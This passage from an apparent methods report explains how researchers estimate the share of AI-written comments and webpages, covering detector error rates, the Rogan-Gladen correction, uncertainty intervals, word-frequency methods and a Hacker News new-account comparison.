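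Li and Wan (2025) found in *Who Writes What* that the accuracy of nearly all the open detectors they tested varied with writers' level of English. For each level, they calculated accuracy from both learners' essays and AI essays that imitated learners at that level, so lower accuracy could mean that a detector missed more AI essays rather than that it wrongly flagged more learners' essays.

All these tests used essays, which people usually plan and revise more than comments. Many people write in their own language and have a model translate the text. According to *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026), the documentation for Pangram 4.1 excludes AI translations from the detector's scope, so its published error rates do not apply to them. Detectors can also miss more AI text in languages other than English. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Pangram 4 caught 71% of AI texts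 in a non-English test, and the open detector caught 36%.

### Why a threshold from essays fails on comments

The choice of threshold can have a large effect on false positives. Li and Wan reproduce results from RAID, a large collection of human and AI texts for testing detectors. Fast-DetectGPT flagged 23.2% of the human texts at a threshold of 0.5 but only 1.7% at 0.95. These thresholds apply to a score between 0 and 1, not directly to the curvature d.

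A threshold that works well on essays can fail on comments because comments are shorter. Suppose human essays have an average Binoculars score of 1, with a standard deviation of 0.03. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 0.05% of the essays fall below the threshold of 0.901. Binoculars averages over tokens, and an average of fewer tokens varies more. For comments a tenth as long, the standard deviation would be about three times as large, and the same threshold would flag about 15% of human comments. With Fast-DetectGPT, shortness more directly lowers sensitivity, as in the example with five tokens.

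People also write comments differently from essays. Slang and typos make a text less predictable, while stock phrases such as "sorry for your loss" make it more predictable, whoever writes it. A reply may make sense only next to the comment it answers, so if the detector gets the reply alone, an answer to a strange question can look unpredictable, as the capybara text did.

Trained classifiers have a related problem when their training data contains few comments. For example, EditLens's training data included Reddit stories but not ordinary Reddit conversations. It may have learned signs of AI writing, such as overuse of "notably", that help detect AI-written stories but rarely appear in a two-sentence reply.

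A researcher can use the forum's baseline of comments from before ChatGPT to choose a better threshold. Comments of 50 to 100 words should have a separate threshold from longer ones. With 1,000 old comments in a length group, the researcher could pick the score that only ten of them exceed, for a false positive rate of about 1%. A rate of 0.1% would require many more old comments, because with 1,000 the threshold would depend on a single comment. Correcting the flagged share for the remaining errors is a separate step.

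### Flags on Reddit from 2022 to 2024

For *Machines in the Crowd?*, La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025) collected 38 million comments and 4 million top-level posts from Reddit and counted detector flags. The data came from 51 subreddits (Reddit's communities), chosen from the 1,000 with the most subscribers. They run from January 2022 to December 2024, which covers the first two years after ChatGPT's release but none of the models that people use now.

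They used Fast-DetectGPT because it is fast and because trained classifiers tend to do worse on conversations than on the news articles and essays they are trained on. To reduce false positives, they dropped every text under 250 tokens (roughly 180 words). This left 9 million of the original 38 million comments, so the results cover only about a quarter of them. They then flagged a text only if its estimated probability of being machine-generated was at least 0.99.

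Most subreddits had few flags in most months. The highest monthly shares of flagged comments were:

| Type of community | Subreddits | Highest share | Where and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information seeking | 13 | 6.33% | r/askscience, July 2023 |
| Social support | 18 | 7.69% | r/malefashionadvice, July 2023 |
| Discussion | 5 | 1.28% | r/politics, September 2023 |
| Identity | 10 | 8.46% | r/teenagers, February 2023 |
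| Chit-chat | 5 | 3.13% | r/funny, May 2023 |

These are extremes, and a type with 18 subreddits has more chances of an unusual month than one with five. The discussion communities had the lowest peak, and La Cava and colleagues suggest that people go there to express their own views and so have less use for a model. But these communities supplied 21% of flagged comments and only 16% of the comments studied, so their overall rate was above average. Every discussion community had a higher rate for top-level posts than for comments. In r/changemyview, where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion, the rate for posts reached 3.45% in the third quarter of 2024.

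Lowering the threshold from 0.99 to 0.95 doubled the flagged share. La Cava and colleagues conclude that actual use of AI was probably broader than they report. That is plausible, but a lower threshold also produces more false positives. In the RAID results, Fast-DetectGPT's false positive rate at 0.95 was higher than the peak flagged share for r/politics. The comparison is rough because RAID contains different kinds of text, but it shows that the extra flags cannot simply be counted as AI-written comments.

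Comments from the months before ChatGPT's release can be used to check the method. The detector flagged comments in r/teenagers throughout this period. La Cava and colleagues looked at some of them and found repetitive text with little punctuation, which they attribute to older text-generating programs. A simpler explanation is that teenagers posted the repetitive text themselves, and the detector flagged it because repetition is easy for a language model to predict. La Cava and colleagues also report that flags across Reddit first rose in November 2022, and they link the rise to ChatGPT. Most of that month's rise must have another cause, because OpenAI released ChatGPT on the last day of November.

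The study also reports that about 2% of active users posted all the flagged comments. These are by definition the users with at least one flagged comment, so the figure does not in itself show strong concentration. Between 10% and 40% of their comments were flagged. Some of them may have used AI regularly, but a user with five long comments and one false alarm would also have a share of 20%, so these figures alone are not enough to identify a group of habitual AI users.

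Finally, La Cava and colleagues compared the scores (upvotes minus downvotes) of flagged and unflagged comments in the 102 combinations of subreddit and month that had at least 50 comments of each kind. For each combination, they drew 1,000 random samples of unflagged comments, each as large as the flagged group, and tested whether the scores differed. They counted a difference as significant if more than half of the samples showed it. They found a significant difference in 26 cases, and flagged comments scored higher in 25 of those. The exception was r/worldnews in June 2023. Their breakdown by subreddit adds up to only 24 cases, and they do not explain the discrepancy.

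The differences were moderate. In r/relationship_advice, which accounts for ten of the cases, a random flagged comment would score higher than a random unflagged one about 64% of the time, leaving ties aside. This does not establish that readers prefer AI writing, since flagged comments were also longer on average in every type of community, and longer comments may get more votes because their writers put more into them. La Cava and colleagues matched comments only by subreddit and month, and acknowledge that topic and the writer's popularity could matter too. Seven of the cases come from r/teenagers between April 2022 and May 2023, so some of them concern comments from before ChatGPT existed. For top-level posts, by contrast, flagged posts scored lower in eight of the 14 significant differences in the breakdown by subreddit and quarter.

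## Turning detector scores into an estimated share

A detector flags some human comments and misses some AI-written ones, so the share of comments it flags usually differs from the share that is AI-written. Researchers who know both error rates can correct for them with a formula from medicine. *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen, 1978) presents the formula and shows that the frequency of positive tests is a bad estimate of how common a disease is.

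### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Let p be the true AI-written share, s the detector's sensitivity and f its false positive rate. The detector flags a fraction s of the AI-written comments and a fraction f of the human ones, so the flagged share q is

q = ps + (1 − p)f

The right-hand side equals f + p(s − f). Subtracting f from both sides and dividing by s − f gives the correction:

p = (q − f) / (s − f)

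The numerator is the flagged share minus the share the detector would flag if people had written everything. The denominator is how much the flagged share would rise if the forum went from entirely human-written to entirely AI-written.

Suppose a detector flags 400 of 10,000 comments, so q is 4%. If its false positive rate is 1% and its sensitivity is 60%, the estimated share is (0.04 − 0.01) / (0.60 − 0.01), or 5.1%, which is about 508 AI-written comments. By this estimate, the detector caught 305 of them, missed 203, and wrongly flagged 95 human-written comments. The correction does not show which 305 of the 400 flags are right.

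The same 400 flags can mean something very different with other error rates. If the detector catches only 20% of AI-written comments, the estimate rises to 15.8%. If sensitivity is 60% but the false positive rate is 3%, the estimate falls to 1.8%, and about 295 of the 400 flags are false alarms. With 4% of comments flagged, the estimates are:

| False positive rate | Sensitivity 20% | Sensitivity 40% | Sensitivity 60% | Sensitivity 80% |
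|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20.0% | 10.0% | 6.7% | 5.0% |
| 1% | 15.8% | 7.7% | 5.1% | 3.8% |
| 2% | 11.1% | 5.3% | 3.4% | 2.6% |
| 3% | 5.9% | 2.7% | 1.8% | 1.3% |
| 4% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If the false positive rate is 4%, false alarms can account for every flag, and the estimate is zero whatever the detector's sensitivity. With a detector that almost never flags human text, sensitivity is the main unknown, and 400 flags could mean that 5% or 20% of the comments are AI-written.

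Researchers can measure the detector's false positive rate by running it on forum comments from before ChatGPT. Sensitivity is harder to measure because nobody has labelled the forum's AI-written comments. Researchers can have language models write replies to old threads and count how many the detector flags, but the result depends on the models, the prompts, and whether AI-edited text counts as AI-written. If it does, they need to measure sensitivity on the mix of lightly and heavily edited comments that people post.

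Error rates can also differ between groups within one study. In *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, Elazar and Antoniak (2026) compared computer science review papers with other papers in the field, using a method that estimates a group's AI-written share from word frequencies. For papers from 2020 to 2022, when the true share should have been almost zero, the method estimated 13.1% for review papers and 1.9% for the others. After correcting each group's estimate with that group's own error rate, they estimated that 21.4% of review papers and 14.0% of other papers from 2023 to 2025 were AI-generated. Using the lower error rate for both groups would have raised the estimate for review papers to about 30%.

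Elazar and Antoniak also assumed that the method missed nothing, which sets s to 100%. This avoids having to measure sensitivity, but it always gives the lowest possible estimate, which would be 3.0% in the example with 400 flags and a 1% false positive rate.

A researcher needs to correct a forum's posts and comments separately before combining the results. In the sampling plan described earlier, with 3,000 long posts and 16,000 long comments, the detector might flag 12% of the posts and 2% of the comments. If its false positive rate is 0.5% for both, but it catches 80% of AI-written posts and only 40% of AI-written comments, the corrected shares are 14.5% and 3.8%. The detector flags more posts than comments, 360 against 320, but the corrected estimates are about 430 AI-written posts and 610 AI-written comments.

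### Carrying the uncertainty into the interval

Researchers estimate all three rates in the formula from samples, so each adds uncertainty. If the samples are independent, the standard error of the estimate is approximately

SE(p) = √[ SE(q)² + p² SE(s)² + (1 − p)² SE(f)² ] / (s − f)

Suppose the 1% false positive rate comes from ten flags among 1,000 old comments, and the 60% sensitivity from 120 flags among 200 comments that models wrote. The estimate of 5.1% then has a 95% interval of about 3.8% to 6.4%. Treating both error rates as exact would give an interval of 4.4% to 5.7%, about half as wide.

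More than half of the variance in this example comes from the false positive rate. Scoring 10,000 old comments instead of 1,000 would narrow the margin from 1.3 percentage points to 0.9. Scoring 100,000 new comments instead of 10,000 would narrow it only to 1.2.

*Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* reports that Rogan and Gladen's own interval performs poorly because it assumes that the errors follow a bell curve. Several common alternatives avoid this assumption but treat sensitivity and the false positive rate as known. Simulation is a practical way to avoid both problems. The researcher draws a plausible value for each of the three rates, puts them into the formula, repeats this thousands of times and reports the middle 95% of the results. For example, with ten flags among 1,000 old comments, plausible false positive rates run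 from about 0.5% to 1.8%, which is not symmetrical around 1%.

Such intervals don't account for the possibility that the 200 test comments differ from the AI-written comments on the forum. If the researcher generated the test comments with one popular model and an operator uses another, whose comments the detector catches 20% of the time, the true share of that operator's comments could be about three times the estimate. Testing several models and reporting an estimate for each shows how much the result depends on the model.

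### When the formula returns nonsense

The correction gives a negative share whenever the flagged share is below the false positive rate. If the detector flags 4% of comments but its false positive rate is 5%, the estimate at 60% sensitivity is −1.8%. Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020) note in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies* that negative estimates are common. If the true share is close to zero, chance alone will produce them about half the time. A clearly negative estimate suggests that the false positive rate was measured on the wrong kind of text, such as essays.

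Replacing a negative estimate with zero is reasonable for a single community, but it biases an average over many communities upward. Among 100 communities without any AI text, about half would get estimates slightly above zero and half slightly below. Setting the negative estimates to zero removes the errors that would have offset the positive ones, so the average comes out above zero even though none of the communities has any AI text.

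The estimate exceeds 100% when the flagged share is higher than the detector's sensitivity. If a detector flags 40% of posts and researchers believe it catches 30% of AI text, with a 1% false positive rate, the formula gives 134%. Either the true sensitivity must be higher or the false positive rate is wrong.

If sensitivity equals the false positive rate, the formula divides by zero. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* explains that a test equally likely to be positive for true cases and for everyone else provides no information about how many true cases there are. If the two rates are close, a small change in the number of flags changes the estimate a lot. With a sensitivity of 5% and a false positive rate of 3%, 400 flags in 10,000 texts give an estimate of 50%, and 440 flags give 70%.

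Impossible results at least alert the researcher. Wrong error rates can just as easily give 1.8% or 15.8%, both of which look reasonable.

### Comparing changes in average scores

Researchers don't need to choose a threshold if they only want to know whether AI text grew faster in some communities than in others. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, needed this comparison to check a result about help-seeking.

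The study first counted posts in 26 communities where people ask for practical information, such as r/legaladvice and r/techsupport, and in 90 hobby communities, such as r/knitting, where a chatbot is less of a substitute. From the winter and spring before ChatGPT's release to the same months a year later, posts in the informational communities rose by about 5% relative to the hobby communities. The uncertainty range included declines of up to 3.4%. Earlier studies of Reddit and the programming site Stack Overflow had mostly reported declines of 8% to 25%.

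But the number of human posts could have fallen while total counts stayed steady, if AI-written posts had replaced them. The smallest decline that earlier work had reported for Reddit was 8.3%. Ibrahim and Zaki calculated that their data rule out a decline of that size unless the AI-written share grew by at least about 5.1 percentage points more in informational communities than in hobby communities.

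To test this, they sampled up to 100 posts and 100 comments per community per month from January 2021 to November 2022 and from January 2024 to November 2025. After dropping texts under 200 characters, they scored 274,411 posts and 223,775 comments with Fast-DetectGPT, which measures how predictable a text is to a language model. They used only each community's average score and did not label any text as human or AI-written.

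Let h be the average score of human text in a group of communities, and let S, the separation, be the number of points by which AI text scores higher. If a share p of the texts is AI-written, the group's average score is h + pS. A detector that gives one group's human writers unusually high scores raises h in both periods, so subtracting the earlier average from the later one removes this bias. Subtracting the change in the hobby communities then removes any drift that both groups share. Dividing the result by S gives how much more the AI-written share grew in informational communities than in hobby communities.

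This is closely related to the Rogan-Gladen correction. If a text scored 1 when flagged and 0 otherwise, h would be the false positive rate and S would be s − f. Comparing the groups removes the need to know h, but researchers still have to measure S.

Ibrahim and Zaki measured it by having four models write a matching text for each of 300 real posts from before ChatGPT. The models wrote post bodies from the real titles, and wrote comments in reply to a given title and body. Three of the models were widely used in 2024 and 2025. The fourth, GLM-5.2, is newer and served as a harder test. Ibrahim and Zaki also scored the comments with Binoculars.

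| Model | Posts: separation | Posts: AUROC | Posts: extra AI share | Comments: AUROC, Fast-DetectGPT | Comments: AUROC, Binoculars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.48 | 0.966 | 2.1 points | 0.794 | 0.939 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.88 | 0.916 | 2.8 points | 0.664 | 0.850 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.75 | 0.889 | 3.0 points | 0.585 | 0.768 |
| GLM-5.2 | 1.56 | 0.875 | 3.4 points | 0.552 | 0.698 |

The average score fell by 0.102 for informational posts and by 0.155 for hobby posts, a difference of 0.053. Dividing this difference by each of the four separations gives the extra AI share in the table, about 2 to 3 percentage points. All four estimates are below 5.1 points, but only the GPT-4o interval, from 0.2 to 4.1 points, excludes 5.1. The GLM-5.2 interval reaches 6.5 points.

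Scores fell in both groups. With the GPT-4o separation, the fall of 0.102 in informational communities alone would mean that the AI-written share had dropped by 4 points from a starting level of almost zero, which is impossible. Something other than AI must therefore have changed how predictable Reddit posts are. The estimate is right only if that change affected both groups equally, and there are reasons to doubt that it did.

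One of them is length. The share of posts long enough to score doubled in hobby communities, from 21% to 42%, but rose proportionally less in informational ones, from 54% to 75%. When Ibrahim and Zaki reweighted the posts to the earlier mix of lengths, the difference barely changed. But when they kept only posts of at least 500 characters, the extra share rose to between 3.5 and 5.6 points. They also ran their analysis of post counts at 66 dates before ChatGPT, when any apparent effect had to be drift, and found that some kinds of community had been drifting apart for years. They report no such test for detector scores, so an extra share of 2 or 3 points could partly reflect changes in how people write.

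For comments, Ibrahim and Zaki found no consistent rise. Fast-DetectGPT detected only GPT-4o's replies well enough to use, and on that basis the AI-written share grew by 5.7 points less in informational communities than in hobby communities. Binoculars gave differences of −0.5 points based on how far it separated GPT-4o's replies from human ones, and −0.8 points based on the same measure for Claude Sonnet 4. Both intervals included zero. Neither detector could reliably distinguish replies by DeepSeek-V3 or GLM-5.2 from human ones, so if people mostly pasted in replies from models like these, the average detector scores would hardly change. The result is therefore evidence against a large difference in easily detectable comments, but much weaker evidence about AI-written comments in general.

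All these figures are relative. An extra 3 points in informational communities could mean that the AI-written share rose from 0% to 4% there and from 0% to 1% in hobby communities, or that it rose to 23% and 20%. Ibrahim and Zaki state that they cannot estimate the total AI-written share of posts. Their result is consistent with Pangram's finding that 11.6% of top-level Reddit posts in its browsing data were AI-generated. They also gave each community equal weight, so the result describes the typical community rather than the typical post.

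### Combining detectors in one model

The largest study of AI-generated text on webpages is a useful test of how to correct for detector errors, although webpages differ too much from comments to show how much of a forum is AI-written. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* covers 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, collected between January 2019 and August 2026. It estimates that 23.6% of pages in August 2026 contained AI-generated or AI-edited text.

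They scored every page with an open detector from Pangram and pages containing English with Binoculars as well. Their model treats each page's true status as unknown. If the two detectors make independent mistakes, the probability that both flag a page is

p s₁s₂ + (1 − p) f₁f₂

where the numbers 1 and 2 mark the detectors' error rates. Similar expressions give the probabilities that only one detector or neither flags it. Agreement between independent detectors can be strong evidence. If 5% of texts are AI-written and each detector has 60% sensitivity and a 1% false positive rate, about 76% of one detector's flags are right, but more than 99% of the texts that both flag are AI-written.

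The model is Bayesian, so the researchers start with a range of plausible values for each unknown quantity and narrow it with data. They estimate prevalence and error rates together, so uncertainty about the error rates widens the interval for prevalence without a separate calculation. They use pages from before 2022 to help estimate the false positive rates and labelled AI text to help estimate sensitivity.

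The model also lets false positive rates vary with a page's language, length, type of web address and position in the web's network of links. The researchers had set the open Pangram detector's threshold for English to flag 1% of human text in a standard test collection, but on webpages from before 2022 it flagged 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of pages that combined English with another language. If they had used the 1% rate with a sensitivity of 72%, roughly what the detector achieved on other English test texts, they would have estimated an AI share of 39% for a set of bilingual pages that contained no AI text. Forums could have similar problems with comments that contain code, quotations or two languages.

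Adding Binoculars helped less than the formula implies. The two detectors' false positives were independent. Of 1.77 million English pages from before 2022, 5,278 were flagged by both, close to the 5,422 expected by chance. But the detectors tended to miss the same AI-written texts. Binoculars also caught far less AI text on real webpages than in tests, and it flagged only 8% to 13% of the recent pages that Pangram flagged. The 23.6% estimate therefore depends mostly on Pangram.

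The estimate also depends on an assumption about how error rates changed over time. A rise in flags after 2022 could come from more AI text or from changes in human-written pages that cause more false positives, and the data cannot fully separate the two. The researchers assumed that error rates shifted once, after the end of 2021, and then stayed the same. With this assumption, estimates from reasonable versions of the model range from 22.3% to 24.2%. In a small trial, they let the false positive rate drift gradually instead. That version fitted the data about equally well and gave final estimates between 9% and 22%, depending on how much drift they allowed. The published interval of 22.9% to 24.4% is so narrow because it doesn't include uncertainty about the single-shift assumption.

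A forum study would face the same ambiguity, since people's comments also change over the years. Users may have picked up phrases from chatbots, or a redesign may have encouraged longer replies. Testing a detector on old comments only measures how often it mislabels human writing from that time.

### Why Pew's figure is 10%

The Pew Research Center found signs of AI authorship on 10% of pages in its July 2026 sample, while another study estimated 23.6% for August. Both studies sampled Common Crawl and used the same open detector from Pangram, so the difference must come from how they used the detector and which pages they counted.

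Comparing only English-language pages widens the gap. Pew sampled only those pages, while the 23.6% covers all languages. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* gives 32.8% for English-only pages, or about 28% when pages that combine English with another language are included. Pew's 10% is therefore most comparable to a figure of roughly 30%.

Part of the gap comes from which pages are counted. The higher estimate includes only pages with at least 500 characters of main text, which excludes about 42% of the pages in the archive. AI text was about twice as common on long pages as on short ones, so leaving out the shortest pages probably raises the share. The researchers estimate that their detector would flag 13% to 19% of English-language pages if they dropped this rule and didn't separate the main text from menus and footers. They write that this range brackets Pew's 10%, but 10%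 is below the range.

Correcting for detector errors explains another part of the gap. Pew reported the share of pages flagged, without correction. It flagged any page scoring at least 0.2, a threshold that also flagged around 1% of pages from before ChatGPT. With that false positive rate and a sensitivity of 72%, the Rogan-Gladen correction raises 10% to about 13%. The corrected share would reach 32.8% only if the detector caught 28% of AI text. It caught more than that in every English test the web study used to calibrate it, though AI text on real webpages may be harder to detect.

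Weighting probably matters little, because both figures describe the average page in the archive. The web study deliberately sampled many pages from well-connected sites, where AI text is less common, and then weighted its results to match the number of pages of each kind. Pew drew a simple random sample, which needs no weights.

Even together, these differences may not explain the whole gap. The detector flagged about 1% of old pages in Pew's study but 4.5% of old English-only pages in the other study, so the two teams' thresholds or text-extraction methods must have changed its results. Pew gave the detector all the text on a page, and menus and footers written by people could have lowered the scores of some AI-written articles. Scoring the same pages both ways would show how much this matters.

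To compare detectors, Pew ran 62,370 pages through Pangram's commercial version 3.3, which agreed with the open detector on 96% of them. When most pages are human-written, chance alone produces high agreement, since two detectors that each flagged a random 5% of pages would agree on about 90%. Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.61. The two detectors still flagged fairly similar shares of pages overall, because pages that only one flagged partly offset pages that only the other flagged.

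## Evidence from writing style and account behaviour

Elazar and Antoniak used word frequencies to estimate AI use across review papers, without judging whether any single paper was AI-written. This is a form of stylometry, which infers who or what wrote a text from measurable habits of style. A small shift in vocabulary is easy to measure across thousands of comments, even though a few words reveal little about any one of them. Account behaviour provides separate evidence, because a program may post at a speed or with a regularity that few people could match, even if its prose seems natural.

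### Finding the blend that fits

Weixin Liang and colleagues treat a collection of texts as a mix of human and AI writing and estimate the proportions that best match the collection's word frequencies. In *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing*, Liang (2026) starts with human texts from before ChatGPT, has a language model write texts of the same kind, and counts how often each word on a list appears in the human and AI sentences. Adjectives worked better than adverbs, verbs or nouns. Liang prefers sentences to whole documents because people are more likely to have ChatGPT write parts of a text than all of it.

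The method then looks for the AI-written share p that makes the observed sentences most probable. It does this by maximising the log-likelihood:

ℓ(p) = Σᵢ log[(1 − p)H(xᵢ) + pA(xᵢ)]

xᵢ records which of the listed words appear in sentence i. H(xᵢ) is the probability that a human-written sentence would contain exactly those listed words, and A(xᵢ) is the same probability for an AI-written sentence. H is the product of the human rate of every listed word that appears and one minus the human rate of every listed word that doesn't. A is the same product calculated with the AI rates.

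An example with two words shows how this works, using whole comments instead of sentences. Suppose "crucial" appears in 2% of human comments and 12% of AI-written ones, while "honestly" appears in 10% of human comments and 2% of AI-written ones. A researcher collects 10,000 comments and counts the words:

| Words in the comment | Expected if all human | Expected if all AI-written | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
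| "crucial" only | 180 | 1,176 | 379 |
| "honestly" only | 980 | 176 | 819 |
| Both | 20 | 24 | 21 |
| Neither | 8,820 | 8,624 | 8,781 |

A share of 20% fits all four rows. For example, 80% of 180 plus 20% of 1,176 is 379. The log-likelihood is about 20 lower at a share of 10% and about 15 lower at 30%, so the observed counts are millions of times more probable at 20% than at either.

The estimate doesn't depend on deciding who wrote any particular comment. In this example, a comment with "crucial" but not "honestly" has a 62% chance of being AI-written. Anyone who flagged all 379 such comments would wrongly accuse 144 people.

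Liang tested the method on conference reviews from before ChatGPT, mixed with AI-written reviews in known proportions. The estimates were within 2.4 percentage points of the true share of AI-written reviews. Three existing detectors, including DetectGPT, did much worse on the same task, each giving almost the same estimate whatever the true share was.

The weakest part of the method is the sample of AI text, because nobody knows which models and prompts people use. If those models put "crucial" in 7% of comments instead of 12%, that word alone would imply a share of 40% instead of 20%. This is also a problem in practice. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most Biomedical Publications Show Signs of LLM-Assisted Writing*, point out that two studies of this type got 35% and 18% for the same computer science abstracts. Liang's estimates stayed accurate when the test reviews were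 generated with a different prompt, but such a test covers only the prompts the researcher thinks of.

Outside scholarly papers, the clearest results concern peer reviews, in which researchers comment on each other's work. After ChatGPT's release, the estimated share of AI-written text rose sharply in reviews for machine learning conferences. In reviews for one 2024 conference, the probability that a sentence contained "commendable" was 9.8 times its earlier level, and the probability for "meticulous" was 34.7 times its earlier level. Reviews for the Nature family of journals showed no significant rise, so a general change in scientific English probably doesn't explain the increase in conference reviews. Proofreading with ChatGPT could not account for that increase either.

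Estimated AI use was also higher among reviewers who rarely replied to authors afterwards. This fits the concern about answerability, although being busy may lead reviewers both to use AI more and to reply less.

Liang also finds AI-assisted text in consumer complaints, job postings, and press releases from companies and the United Nations. Of these, the complaints are most like forum comments, because ordinary people write them about their own experiences. But a complaint goes to an institution and may benefit from formal wording, which gives people a reason to use AI that they wouldn't have in a casual thread.

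### Comparing word use with its earlier trend

In the excess-vocabulary method, researchers project a word's frequency from its trend in the years before ChatGPT, then compare the projection with its current frequency. This requires no examples of AI text. Published studies have mostly applied the method to scholarly writing, where large dated archives are easy to get.

Holzwarth and colleagues used the current version on 1.19 million biomedical papers. They fitted a straight line to each word's frequency from 2018 to 2022 and extended it to 2025. By that trend, the word "these" should have appeared in 33% of abstracts in December 2025, but it appeared in 50%. The Rogan-Gladen correction then applies, with a word in place of a detector:

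p = (q − h) / (a − h)

Here p is the share of texts that a model wrote or edited, and q is the observed share of all texts that contain the word. The expected share of human-written texts that contain it, h, replaces the false positive rate, and the share of texts written or edited by a model that contain it, a, replaces the sensitivity. Researchers can estimate h from the trend but don't know a. Since a cannot be more than 1, setting it to 1 gives the lowest possible value of p. For "these" the result is 0.17 / 0.67, so a model wrote or edited at least 25% of the abstracts if the trend is right.

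A single word gives only a loose minimum for the share of AI-assisted texts, because many of those texts don't contain it. Holzwarth and colleagues therefore counted texts with at least one word from a set, drawn from 379 words that had become unusually common. With a large enough set, nearly every AI-assisted text contains at least one of the words, which brings the minimum closer to the true share, but the estimate becomes unstable if nearly every human text contains one too. The researchers tried sets of different sizes, discarded those with large standard errors, and used the set that gave the highest minimum. In simulations with 100,000 documents a year, the results were within two percentage points of the true share.

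By this method, 89% of the biomedical papers from December 2025 contained signs of AI writing or editing. A single reworded paragraph may be enough for a paper to count, so this figure is not the share of papers written by AI.

Short comments make the method much less informative. Suppose a word appears in 5% of human comments and 15% of AI-written ones, and 20% of a forum's comments are AI-written. The word will appear in 7% of all comments, and the method's minimum estimate of the AI-written share will be only 2.1%. Larger sets of words help, but even a large set will miss many 30-word replies. A researcher could analyse all the comments that each account posted in a month as one text, but the result would describe the share of accounts that used AI at least once, not the share of comments written by AI.

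A forum's vocabulary can also change because people discuss something new. In *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing*, Gray (2025) checks for changes unrelated to AI by tracking control words that models aren't expected to overuse. In 2024, the share of papers containing "red", "blue" or "yellow" was only 0.6 percentage points above its earlier trend, while the share containing at least two of eight words associated with AI was 12.2 points above. A forum study could use control words in the same way, but colour words wouldn't show whether an election had made "crucial" more common. To account for changes in topic, the researcher has to compare threads on similar topics.

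People can also avoid the words that researchers track. Gray reports that several of these words stopped spreading in spring 2024, just after researchers publicised them, while less well-known ones kept spreading. Gray suggests that words which models use less than people do are harder to fake, because an author can easily delete "delves" but can't so easily add missing words where they sound natural.

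### New accounts on Hacker News

In February 2026, a blogger who suspected that bots had overrun Hacker News compared about 700 comments from the site's feed of recent comments with about 700 from its feed for newly registered accounts. marginalia.nu's *New accounts on HN 10x more likely to use EM-dashes* (2026) gives these results:

| Share of comments that | New accounts | General feed |
|---|---|---|
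| Contain em dashes, arrows or similar symbols | 17.47% | 1.83% |
| Mention AI or language models | 18.67% | 11.8% |

The general feed is mostly comments by established accounts but can include some by new ones, so the gap between the two groups may be slightly wider than the table shows. The headline simplifies the result, because the count includes arrows and other symbols as well as em dashes.

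The difference in symbols has a p-value of 7 × 10⁻²⁰, so chance is a poor explanation for it. The difference in mentions of AI has a p-value of 0.0018. Calculations like these normally treat every comment as independent, but a single account that posts often and uses a dash every time can add many comments to the total. Counting one comment per account would avoid this problem.

Applying the excess vocabulary formula to the gap gives a rough estimate of AI use. If people with new accounts used the symbols as rarely as everyone else, at least 16% of the new accounts' comments would be AI-written or AI-edited. If models used the symbols in only half their comments, the share would be about 32%. Both figures assume that AI is the only reason for the gap, an assumption that marginalia.nu did not test.

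One alternative explanation is that people have picked up AI habits. In the blog post *Content for Content's Sake*, the programmer Ronacher (2026) fears that reading so much AI text is making him write like a model. He used the word "substrate" in a talk, then started to see it everywhere and found that his coding agent overused it too. But regular users of Hacker News also read a lot of AI text, and they rarely use the symbols. Imitation could explain a tenfold gap only if newcomers were far more prone to it, and there is no obvious reason why they would be.

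The symbols could also come from software, since many phones and word processors turn two hyphens into an em dash, and some programs turn a hyphen and a bracket into an arrow. If newcomers write on phones or draft their comments elsewhere more often than regulars do, their comments will contain more of these symbols even without AI. Phones made these substitutions long before ChatGPT, so the effect could be measured in comments that new accounts posted in February 2022. If 8% of those comments contained the symbols, the minimum AI share for 2026 would fall from 16% to about 10%.

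Newcomers may also be different kinds of people from established users. Someone who registers to announce a product may write more carefully than someone who has argued on the site for ten years. The higher rate of AI mentions suggests that newcomers have different interests, and people interested in AI may be more likely to have it polish their comments. Comparing comments within the same threads would remove much of the difference in topic, but not the effect of moderation, which bans some accounts before they become established.

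AI use is still the most plausible explanation for a large part of the gap. Software and differences between newcomers can easily double or triple the use of a symbol, but they seem less likely to multiply it by ten. The symbols can't be used to tell a bot from a newcomer who asked ChatGPT to fix their English, and dang found many users who had done the latter. The blogger also noticed new accounts that posted strings of random characters. These may be broken programs, but language models rarely write like that, and the characters could have been typed accidentally by a phone in somebody's pocket.

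### Changes within one author's history

Comparing an author with their own earlier comments avoids many of these problems. Someone who has always used em dashes will not look suspicious, nor will someone whose second-language English has always been formal. Earlier writing is also a useful baseline for groups. In data from Holzwarth and colleagues, papers from countries where most people are not native English speakers contained far fewer of the marker words before 2023 than papers from English-speaking countries. By 2025 the two groups had almost the same rate, so a comparison using only that year's papers would miss the change.

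A researcher can look for AI use on a forum by comparing users' recent comments with those they wrote before ChatGPT, provided there are enough earlier comments. The researcher uses the earlier comments to measure each user's usual sentence length, punctuation and choice of common words, and how much these normally vary from month to month. Suppose a user put an em dash in 2 of 200 comments before 2023 and in 45 of 100 comments in early 2026. A difference this large is almost certainly not chance. If the user's sentence length and vocabulary changed in the same week as their em dash use, they probably started using a new tool. A gradual change over three years would fit imitation of AI writing better.

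An account's writing can also change suddenly because the user bought a new phone, moved from casual threads to technical ones, or sold the account. Comparing comments of similar length on similar topics helps control for the move between threads. Comments from before and after a known change of phone could help control for the phone, but outsiders rarely know when a user changed phones.

Checking more accounts produces more false positives. If a test wrongly detects a style change in one user in a thousand, running it on 10,000 users whose style did not change will flag about ten of them. Researchers can run the same test on two periods before ChatGPT's release to estimate how often people's style changes for other reasons.

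New accounts have no earlier comments, so the method can't explain the gap on Hacker News. It is also easy to defeat, because an author can give a model a hundred of their old comments and ask for a reply in the same style. The method works best for people who started using AI openly or carelessly, and worst for operators who create new accounts for a campaign.

### What account behaviour can reveal

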